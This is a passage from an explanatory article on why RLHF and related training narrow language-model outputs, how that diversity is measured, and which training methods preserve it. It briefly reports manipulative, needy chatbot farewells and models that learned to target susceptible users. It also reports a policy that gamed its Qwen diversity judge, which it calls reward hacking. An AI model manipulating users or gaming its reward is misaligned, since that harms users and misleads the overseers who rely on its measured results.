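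In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. If people do stop using it, a reward based on long-term retention would discourage some of the replies that a reward based on the next message encourages.

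## Why maximising a reward narrows what a model produces

Even if a reward favours only good outputs, selecting the highest-scoring ones can be enough to make a model's outputs more alike. Suppose 10% of an assistant's bedtime stories end with a joke, and the reward model always scores those highest. If the assistant writes four stories and keeps the one with the highest score, the kept story lacks a joke ending only when all four do. That happens 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so 34% of kept stories end with a joke.

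Chai's app selected replies in this way but never trained its chatbot on them, so each new set of candidates was as varied as the last. Rejection sampling also trains the policy on the selected stories. If the policy imitates them exactly, 34% of its stories will end with a joke. A second round of selection and training raises the share to 81%, and a third to over 99%. Three rounds of choosing from four have the same effect as one round of choosing from 64.

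Real training is more complicated. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate examples can end up either less varied or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. Reward models also rarely favour one kind of output every time. If stories with a joke won only 55% of comparisons with stories without one, their share would still rise in every round, but choosing the better of two would take about 44 rounds to raise it from 10% to 90%.

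### A small gap in reward

For any two outputs, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

odds after training = odds in the reference model × exp( gap in reward / β )

Suppose the reference model writes a dragon story and a lighthouse story equally often, and the dragon story scores 1.0 and the lighthouse story 0.8. The table shows how often the best policy produces each one. The last column covers a different case, in which two stories have the same score but the reference model writes one nine times as often as the other.

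| β | Equally common, rewards 1.0 and 0.8 | Reference split 90 to 10, equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 to 45 | 90 to 10 |
| 0.1 | 88 to 12 | 90 to 10 |
| 0.05 | 98 to 2 | 90 to 10 |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a reward gap of 0.2 means that users would pick the dragon story over the lighthouse story 55% of the time. At β = 1, the policy also tells the dragon story 55% of the time. At β = 0.05, the same slight preference almost eliminates the lighthouse story. If the rewards are equal, changing β doesn't change the proportions, so training never restores a good story that the reference model rarely told.

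The value of β means little by itself, because halving it has the same effect as doubling every reward. GRPO divides a group's rewards by their standard deviation, so in a large group containing only these two stories, their advantages differ by at least 2, whether their rewards differ by 0.2 or by 0.002. With β = 0.1, the optimum would then give the lighthouse story less than one chance in a hundred million. Training would stall before that, once groups no longer contained a lighthouse story, but a tiny error in the reward model could still determine which story the model keeps producing.

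### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

Korbak and Perez (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone inevitably leads to collapse, because the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. They show that adding a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, turns the problem into Bayesian inference, a standard way of revising beliefs. The reference model supplies the initial beliefs, the reward acts as evidence, and the best policy is the revised belief. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), this kind of training avoids collapse "due to its KL penalty". Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on the same property in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* when they train a model to write faulty reasoning steps. They argue that the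 penalty leaves every output with some probability.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make even the optimal policy narrow. They count a policy as diverse only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, which they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two outputs that were equally likely before training makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The model would almost certainly never produce the lower-reward output, even over billions of samples.

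Both arguments use the same formula, and both are correct. Korbak and Perez's result means that every output the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this probability can still be so small that the output almost never appears. This is consistent with the Bayesian view, because strong evidence can lead to near-certainty, and a small β makes the reward count as very strong evidence.

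GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is more useful for someone using the product, but their conclusion depends on β. Shah and colleagues tested values from 0.05 to 1. At β = 1, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output only 1.1 times as likely as the worse one. A developer can therefore preserve variety by choosing a higher β, but the model then learns less from the reward.

However, a single β can't balance every pair of outputs, because different pairs become equally likely at different values of β. Suppose the dragon story has a reward of 1.0 and a starting probability of 10%, and the lighthouse story has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 90%. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.2 / ln 9, or about 0.09. At β = 0.2, the lighthouse story still has a 77% probability, and at β = 0.05, the dragon story has an 86% probability. In one of the team's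 simulations, the formula predicted that the more likely of two good outputs would change at β = 0.132, and the change occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

Researchers also disagree about which type of penalty to use. The standard reverse KL divergence averages over the policy's outputs, while the forward version averages over the reference model's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the reverse version "mode-seeking" and argue that researchers have neglected the alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition applies to models too simple to match their target distribution, and that large generators are not that simple. They think the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than whether the penalty is forward or reverse.

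The direction of the penalty seems to matter more than they imply. By their own formula, the policy still narrows with the forward penalty, but far more slowly than with the reverse one. With the forward penalty, the two equally common stories split 81 to 19 at β = 0.1 and 89 to 11 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.001, the lighthouse story would still be one story in 400, whereas the reverse penalty would practically eliminate it.

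These figures describe the optimum. Shah and colleagues showed that the usual GRPO code optimises for something slightly different, so a real model may end up narrower or more varied than the formula predicts.

### How common outputs gain on equally good ones

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising average reward creates pressure towards collapse even between equally good outputs. They study a simple policy that picks from a fixed list of outcomes and follows the gradient of its average reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and let aᵢ be its reward minus the current average. For any two outcomes i and j,

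rate of change of ln( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability, because the policy learns from an outcome only as often as it produces it. Suppose a rabbit story and a lighthouse story both score 1 and have probabilities of 50% and 30%, while a garbled story scores 0 and has a probability of 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both good stories have an advantage of 0.2. The rabbit story's update is 0.10 and the lighthouse story's is 0.06, so the rabbit story's lead grows. By the time the garbled story has fallen to 1%, the rabbit story has risen to 78% and the lighthouse story has fallen to 21%.

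Sinha and colleagues' proof shows that a policy can become too narrow before it reaches its optimum, and it may stay that way if training stops early. They also claim that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty only opposes it, but the proof doesn't establish this. It contains no KL term, and with one, the optimum keeps the two good stories in their original ratio of 5 to 3. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

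Their experiments support the practical concern. On a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7, the model trained with GRPO ended up choosing the first nearly 100% of the time. It did so even though it had found both early in training and the objective included a bonus for randomness. A plot that can be worded in many ways might gain a similar advantage over one that can't.

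The team also trained a Gemma model with four billion parameters on puzzles with several valid answers, using GRPO with a KL penalty. Repeated sampling from the trained model found only 10–32% of the valid answers, depending on the type of puzzle. Sampling from a model trained with a version of GRPO designed to remove the effect found far more. None of these experiments used human feedback.

Limited sampling adds to the problem, because training can reinforce only the answers the model happens to produce. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that when every correct answer earns the same reward, training is more likely to reinforce the correct solutions that were more common in the original model. In a group of eight attempts, a solution with a 10% probability appears at least once 57% of the time, but one with a 1%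 probability appears only 8% of the time.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured how prolonged training affects a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, its first-attempt success rate on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, which suggests that it lost some of its rarer solutions.

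### A preference for familiar text

With a KL penalty and equal rewards, the optimum leaves the reference model's proportions alone. This no longer holds if the people who judge the outputs prefer typical ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference *typicality bias* and, apart from a noise term, write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer. The logarithm of its probability under the reference model measures how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. The best policy is then proportional to

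π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(y)/β )

Suppose the reference model produces two equally good stories in a ratio of 90 to 10. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the odds rise from 9 to 81 and the split becomes about 99 to 1. In this case, lowering β does make the policy narrower.

The idea draws on older psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and find text more truthful when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how helpfulness ratings varied with typicality. More typical answers were rated more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 (± 0.07) using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 (± 0.07) using another.

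This is good evidence that the annotators favoured typical answers, but it is unclear how much this affects training. The team estimated α from the log-probability per word fragment, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 300 fragments, the equivalent α would be about 0.002, which matters a lot at β = 0.001 but hardly at all at β = 0.1. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, so if the typical answer was clearer or better organised, the annotators were right to find it more helpful.

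Where the bias exists, collecting more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias, because it is part of the preferences being estimated.

### One reward for different tastes

Suppose 60% of families want the rabbit story and 40% want the lighthouse story, and each family scores its favourite 1 and the other 0. A single reward model learns the averages, 0.6 and 0.4. The gap is 0.2, so a policy that began with an even split produces the rabbit story 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. If the reward model instead learned from choices between the two stories, the Bradley-Terry gap would be ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the policy would produce the rabbit story 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

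If the assistant knows nothing about a family, favouring the majority makes sense for a single request. An 88 to 12 split gives 58% of families the story they want, compared with 50% for an even split. But families can ask again, and after two stories an even split has given 75% of them one they wanted, compared with 68% for the 88 to 12 split. A reward that scores each story separately therefore favours a policy that is worse for families who ask twice.

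Averaging can also favour an output that is nobody's first choice. Suppose there is a third story, about a teddy bear, that every family scores 0.65. It has the highest average reward of the three. If all three stories start out equally common, then at β = 0.05 the policy produces the teddy bear story 73% of the time, the rabbit story 27% and the lighthouse story 0.5%.

These examples are only arithmetic, but researchers have raised the same concern about annotators. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Chakraborty and colleagues suggested that a single reward model can't capture diverse preferences, and Xiao and colleagues showed that training with a KL penalty tends to amplify majority-style answers.

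If the prompt includes notes about each family, the policy can learn to tell every family its favourite, much as Williams and colleagues' models learned to target susceptible users.

### Which causes apply to live products

| Cause | Evidence so far | Does it apply to user signals? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated selection | Arithmetic that holds for any score | Yes, if the company trains on the selected outputs |
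| Small gaps in reward | Proof for any reward, plus simulations | Yes, but the effect depends on β and the scale of the reward |
| Common outputs gaining on equally good ones | Grids, puzzles, molecules and mathematics | Probably, when the policy trains on its own outputs |
| Preference for typical text | Annotators' ratings | Plausible, but not shown for hearts or clicks |
| Averaging over tastes | Follows from using one reward for everyone | Yes, unless the model can tell users apart |

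Small gaps in reward are a bigger problem when the reward comes from user signals than when it comes from checkable answers. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem both score exactly 1. A reward model trained on hearts will almost never predict the same chance of a heart for two stories, even if families like them equally. In that case the gap is only prediction error, but training still favours the story with the higher score.

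Meta's test with hearts may show the effect of selection. Choosing the best of four outputs can at most quadruple the share of a rare kind of output in one round, and replies containing "bye" were 3.9 times as common in the aggressive version as in the baseline. The closeness to four could be a coincidence, since the team also trained on two other rewards, and the frequency of one word is weak evidence about how varied the replies were otherwise.

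Most user signals also don't capture repetition. A family may love a story about a rabbit on Monday and be tired of it by Friday, but a reward model given only the current conversation scores it the same on both days. If the family stops using the app, retention falls, but the company can't tell from that number that repetition was the cause.

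## How much outputs have narrowed, and how it is measured

Whether an assistant's bedtime stories have become more alike depends on what counts as a difference. Researchers use four main kinds of measure, which can rank the same sets of stories in opposite orders.

### Words, distances, meanings and judgements

The simplest measure is *word overlap*. Researchers count the words, or short runs of words, that two outputs share, and treat less overlap as more diversity. This is quick to compute and easy to check, but rewording a story lowers the overlap even if the plot stays the same.

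*Embedding distance* tries to get closer to meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two stories, their similarity is

cos(u, v) = u · v / ( |u| |v| )

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually average the similarity over all pairs of outputs. Subtracting it from 1 gives the distance.

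To measure the *number of distinct meanings*, researchers sort the outputs into groups that tell the same story and count the groups. A plot that turns up once in a hundred stories adds little variety, so researchers often report an effective number, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of outputs in group i. If eight of ten stories use the rabbit plot and two use the lighthouse plot, the effective number is 1.65 rather than 2. The related *Vendi score* uses embedding similarities instead of groups. Two stories with a similarity of 0.8 have a Vendi score of about 1.4.

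The fourth kind is a direct *judgement of sameness* by people or a language model. Researchers often use such judgements to form the groups, too.

Consider three short summaries:

1. A rabbit loses her mitten and finds it at bedtime.
2. Hedgehog's scarf goes missing but turns up before he sleeps.
3. A rabbit finds her mitten and loses it at bedtime.

| Pair | Words in common | Distinct plots |
|---|---|---|
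| 1 and 2 | 0 of 10 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 of 10 | 2 |

The first pair of stories has the most variety possible when measured by word overlap, and the second pair has none. Counting plots reverses the order, because even a five-year-old would notice that a lost thing turns up in time for sleep in the first two stories, while the third ends with the loss.

The same problem occurs with real outputs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each pair, two people with engineering-related degrees judged whether both solutions used the same approach, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. Word overlap and embedding distance often did not match their judgements, partly because correct solutions share a lot of set-up whatever the approach. Light rewording could also make two solutions with the same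 approach score as further apart than two with different approaches.

GPT-5.2 did better as a judge, matching the final human labels on 85% of the pairs. Its label differed from theirs on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both people had given the same answer. But approaches to a mathematics problem are probably easier to tell apart than ideas in a story, so it may be less accurate on stories.

### A river, many times over

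*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on requests with many possible good answers. Its main tests used 100 of the 26,070 such requests taken from WildChat. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that allowed a fair amount of randomness. The paper gives detailed results for 25 models, using embedding similarity as the main measure.

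When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues report that the answers formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

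When people estimated how many reasonable answers each request allowed, 19% of the estimates were below three. But the models' answers were only slightly more varied when requests seemed to allow more. Average similarity was 0.80 for requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and compared the ratings with six reward models' scores. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers that people liked about equally. This matters because a small, mistaken gap in reward can be enough to eliminate a good output during training. Some of the drop in agreement is only statistical, though, since correlations tend to shrink when the things being compared barely differ.

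Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data, text written by other models and preference training as possible causes of the similarity, but leave the question to future work.

### What the re-analysis disputes

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) challenged three parts of this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They generated new answers with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and re-examined answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models.

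The first dispute is over whether the answers form two clusters. The original figure reduces each answer's embedding to two dimensions, but in the new data two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and record its metaphor for time. In the original data, 90.2% of answers compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. One metaphor dominated, with a long tail of rare ones, and weaving did not form a second cluster.

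This correction doesn't make the models look more varied. A user who asks for a metaphor about time will get a river nine times out of ten, which is arguably worse than if the answers fell into two clusters of similar size. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it's a poor guide to how repetitive models are in general.

They argue that the tail of rare metaphors matters because a better prompt could draw them out. That is reasonable, but the tail in their data is thinner than it looks, because much of it comes from five models that often listed several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86.

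The second dispute is about the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarities they measured with those between answers to unrelated requests, which are close to 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that, because they share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity was 0.70–0.72, not far below the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence.

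| Pairs of answers | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To unrelated requests | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20–32% |
| To the same request, all pairs from one model | 61% |

So a good part of the measured similarity comes simply from answering the same request. A gap of two to three times remains. (The 61% comes from a sampling method called min-p, which is supposed to increase variety, and the original paper's standard settings gave even more repetition.)

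The gap still can't show that models are less varied than people, because neither team has a usable set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that does so constantly may only be matching how often people do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers, but they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

The lack of a comparison figure also weakens one of the results on similarity between models. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and selected the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. The number would be one if every model wrote only in its own way, and about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Eight is closer to one, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent writers.

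The third dispute is about remedies. Because min-p sampling left most of the repetition in place, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need more general solutions during training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method can't represent everything a developer might do after training, and that an earlier re-analysis led by Schaeffer found no evidence that min-p increases variety.

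They then tried five new wordings of the request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the embedding-based measures of diversity in most comparisons. Among answers the labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that couldn't be classified roughly doubled. Prompting therefore makes answers more varied by embedding-based measures, but the evidence that it produces more ideas is weak. The team didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

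The claim that individual models repeat themselves still holds. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within the newer models they tested, almost the same as in the original study. But the two-cluster description is not supported, and the original baseline made the similarity look more unusual than it is. Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026.

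### Which stage of training loses the variety

Neither paper compares a model before and after a particular kind of training. Kirk and colleagues did so in 2024 and found that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) refines this result by measuring how much variety is lost at each stage. It uses the seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after every stage.

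Three lines of training start from the same base model. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and its imitation stage uses 2.3 million examples from only two other models. The Instruct line answers directly and learns from a broader mix of sources. Both then go through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The RL-Zero line skips imitation and DPO.

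Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and contested questions. They removed the written reasoning and measured only the final answers. The table shows changes in average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
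| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full lines, imitation caused the largest loss of diversity, before any preference training. Yang and colleagues similarly found that most sycophancy was already present after imitation. RLHF is therefore not the only cause of narrow outputs, although DPO still removed almost a quarter of the original diversity in the Instruct line.

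Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to their training data. This is plausible, since answers from two teachers would vary less than answers from many. But the Instruct line started its imitation stage from the Think model after imitation, not from the base model. Its figure of −38 therefore combines the earlier loss with a partial recovery, so comparing the two lines doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

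The stories show the same pattern as the rabbit and hedgehog example, on a larger scale. In the Think line, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final one, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only wording would have concluded that the stories were becoming more diverse.

A language model judge also preferred the final stories from the Think and Instruct lines to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. However, the judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a model for writing sixteen similar ones. RL-Zero's stories stayed varied, but the judge preferred them to the base model's in only about half of comparisons, and RL-Zero was far less accurate at mathematics than the other two lines.

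If a base model gives many different wrong answers and training removes them, its outputs become less varied but more useful. Counting only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on one programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. The same calculation isn't possible for stories and contested questions, because they have no correct answers to filter by.

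Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the narrowing solely through changes made after training. They tested this by stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning, which made the models less accurate and restored almost no variety. This result rules out one remedy but, like the test of min-p, doesn't rule out others, such as better prompts.

### Whether users can still ask for something else

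A model that nearly always tells the rabbit story is less of a problem if it will tell a different one on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes *default collapse*, in which a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from *steerability*, the model's ability to take another perspective when the user asks for it. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes with meat by default but still be able to suggest vegan ones on request.

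The team trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable solutions, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. Each training run rewarded only one side. They then used new dilemmas to test which side the model chose by default and whether it could take either side when instructed.

With imitation training, the models soon chose the rewarded side on nearly every new question. At first they could still argue the other side, but they became less able to as training continued. By the end, Llama almost never followed both instructions. RLHF and DPO had a similar effect, which was larger with a weaker KL penalty. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words instead of picking an option, but it eventually declined too.

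Dierking and colleagues described one perspective and asked the models which of two answers expressed it. The models lost this ability at about the same rate as they lost the ability to follow steering instructions, so they didn't seem to be refusing. A short round of training on such recognition questions brought Llama from near zero back to over 90% on both recognition and steering, while it largely kept its new default. The questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice. Still, the recovery suggests that the other perspective had become hard to reach rather than disappeared.

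Prompts may not always fix narrow outputs, because the training that narrows a model's default outputs can also make it worse at following prompts. Live products probably apply much less pressure than the main runs, which treated one side as right on every question, because users disagree and companies combine several rewards. Dierking and colleagues say their set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models.

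### More wordings, fewer methods

Diversity measures can also be part of the reward, and then their faults affect the model itself. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen models to solve mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They then had GPT-5.2 count the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. DIVER, an existing method, adds a reward for variety in either wording or equations.

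| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DIVER, varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Rewarding varied wording left both models with fewer approaches than ordinary GRPO did, even though wording became more varied during much of the training. About 81% of the increase in wording variety came from differences between solutions that used the same approach. Rewarding varied equations helped the smaller model slightly and hurt the larger one.

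Rewarding different approaches directly didn't work either. The team used a smaller Qwen model as the judge during training and GPT-5.2 as an independent check. In one run, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. The policy had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge counted as different, which is a form of reward hacking. A company that rewards variety would therefore need to check the result with a measure it hadn't used in training.

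### No before-and-after figures from a live product

None of these studies measures a generator's diversity before and after training on live user signals. The controlled experiments trained models on example answers, preference pairs or checkable tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested commercial models, but outsiders can't compare those with versions trained without user feedback. Meta's counts of catchphrases and emojis come from live characters, but a character can use fewer of both and still repeat the same jokes.

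A company that runs A/B tests already has what it needs to fill this gap. It could give the same prompts to the old and new versions of its model, sample several answers from each, and have people group the answers by meaning. It should also check what individual users receive over several weeks, since variety across users doesn't guarantee variety for any one of them.

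## Training methods that keep outputs diverse

A developer who wants varied outputs can change the pairs a model trains on, the reward, the objective, the model's input, or just how answers are sampled from the trained model. Researchers have tried all five, mostly on small open models, using reward models or language models to score the outputs. The results therefore show how each method affects automatic scores, but are only indirect evidence of what users would notice.

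### Choosing different training pairs

DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the DPO loss but pairs a rare good answer with a common poor one.

1. The policy writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form a good group, and those near the bottom form a poor group. A threshold ρ sets the width of both. At ρ = 30%, each covers 30% of the range.
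3. The most unusual answer in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the least unusual answer in the poor group becomes the rejected one.

An answer can count as unusual if the policy gives it a low probability, its words are rare in the pool, or a language model selects it as unusual.

Suppose the policy writes two good rabbit stories that score 0.95 and 0.90, a lighthouse story that scores 0.80, a hedgehog story that scores 0.20 and a clumsy rabbit story that scores 0.10. Ordinary DPO would use the best rabbit story as the chosen response and the clumsy one as the rejected response, which makes good rabbit stories more likely but not lighthouse stories. At ρ = 30%, the lighthouse story is in the good group. If the policy writes lighthouse stories less often than rabbit stories, DivPO uses the lighthouse story as the chosen response and the clumsy rabbit story as the rejected one.

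In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of these people Astrid. The published percentages imply that 10,000 attempts produced about 1,100 different values per attribute with the original model, 850 after online DPO and 5,400 after online DivPO. The original model also failed to produce the required format more than half the time, so fewer of its answers could add new values. But DivPO trained on the single prompt used in the test, and this version chose its pairs by word rarity, so the test measured almost exactly what the training had selected.

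The second test asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. The 74.6% figure appears in the abstract as an increase in "story diversity", but it comes from the word lists. When the original Llama model turned the lists into full paragraphs, sixteen stories based on DivPO's lists contained 814 different words, 15% more than the 708 in sixteen stories based on DPO's, though this count doesn't measure how much the plots varied.

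### Adding difference to the reward

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, build variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier trained on human judgements to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. For answer i in a group of n,

reward = quality of answer i × (number of other answers that differ from it) / (n − 1)

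As printed, the paper's classifier formula assigns 1 to equivalent answers, which would reward repetition, but its worked example counts the answers that differ.

Suppose DARLING scores four answers with qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and the first three are equivalent. Each of the first three differs from only one of the three others, the fourth, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The fourth differs from all the others and keeps its 0.7. Training on quality alone would make the first three more likely and the fourth less likely, because the average quality is 0.85. With DARLING the average reward is 0.4, so the advantages change sign and training favours the fourth.

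Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, using an existing reward model to score quality. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. It also shows how many distinct answers each model gave when it answered the same NoveltyBench prompt repeatedly.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Distinct answers |
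|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Ordinary GRPO more than halved the number of distinct answers the smaller model gave. DARLING restored that number and also improved quality, which Li and colleagues attribute to wider exploration during training. Part of the gain may instead come from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which DARLING also does. The count of distinct answers somewhat overstates DARLING's benefit, because NoveltyBench sorts answers with a classifier trained on the same human judgements as the one in DARLING's reward.

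In one example, a user asks for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the whole thought process. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long justification that the user had asked it to leave out.

Another weakness of multiplying is that the result depends on which quality counts as zero. In the example above, a different answer with a quality of 0.2 would score 0.2 and lose to the three equivalent ones, which score 0.3 each. If the developer added 1 to every quality score, the different answer would win, 1.2 to 0.63. A company that used Bradley-Terry scores would have to choose the zero, and that choice would determine how bad an unusual answer could be and still become more likely through training.

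### Changing the objective

Sinha and colleagues trace collapse to the fact that a policy learns more from the outcomes it produces more often. Their remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability, estimated from its share of the current group:

scaled reward = reward / share of the group with that outcome

Suppose a group of eight contains five rabbit stories and three lighthouse stories, all with a reward of 1. Dividing each reward by its plot's share of the group gives each rabbit story 1.6 and each lighthouse story 2.67, so each plot earns 8 in total. The average is 2, so rabbit stories have negative advantages and lighthouse stories have positive ones until the two plots are equally common. Sinha and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the balance point gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

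The test used a grid with several regions of equally high reward. In two dimensions, the grid had four such regions, and GRPO put most of its probability on one of them. The scaled version of GRPO covered all four, and its distance from the ideal distribution was about a ninth of standard GRPO's. In four dimensions, scaling reduced the distance by only 29%.

Probabilities proportional to reward are a poor target for most writing. If one excellent story gets a reward of 1 and a hundred dull ones get 0.1 each, the excellent story has only about a 9% chance of being produced. The method also requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same outcome. This is obvious on a grid, but two wordings of the rabbit story would count as two rare outcomes unless something grouped them.

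d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, keep the rewards as they are and add practice. They work on tasks where a program can check an answer and also identify which solution it is. The first time the policy finds a solution, the software stores one example of it. Later training returns to every stored solution equally often, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a hundred times. Across three model sizes and five kinds of task, this improved both accuracy and variety. For a product trained on hearts, the stored examples could be well-liked stories with different plots, but somebody would again have to decide which plots were different.

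### Rewarding a whole set

The methods so far give a score to each output. A developer can instead score a set of outputs by how much it covers. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, do this with a list of types that should appear, such as colours. If r_d(x) is how strongly image x shows type d, then with equal weights a set of k images scores

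G = Σ_d max over the k images of r_d(x)

Only the best example of each type counts toward the set's score. An image gets credit for a type if removing it would lower that score, so the second-best red picture gets no credit for being red.

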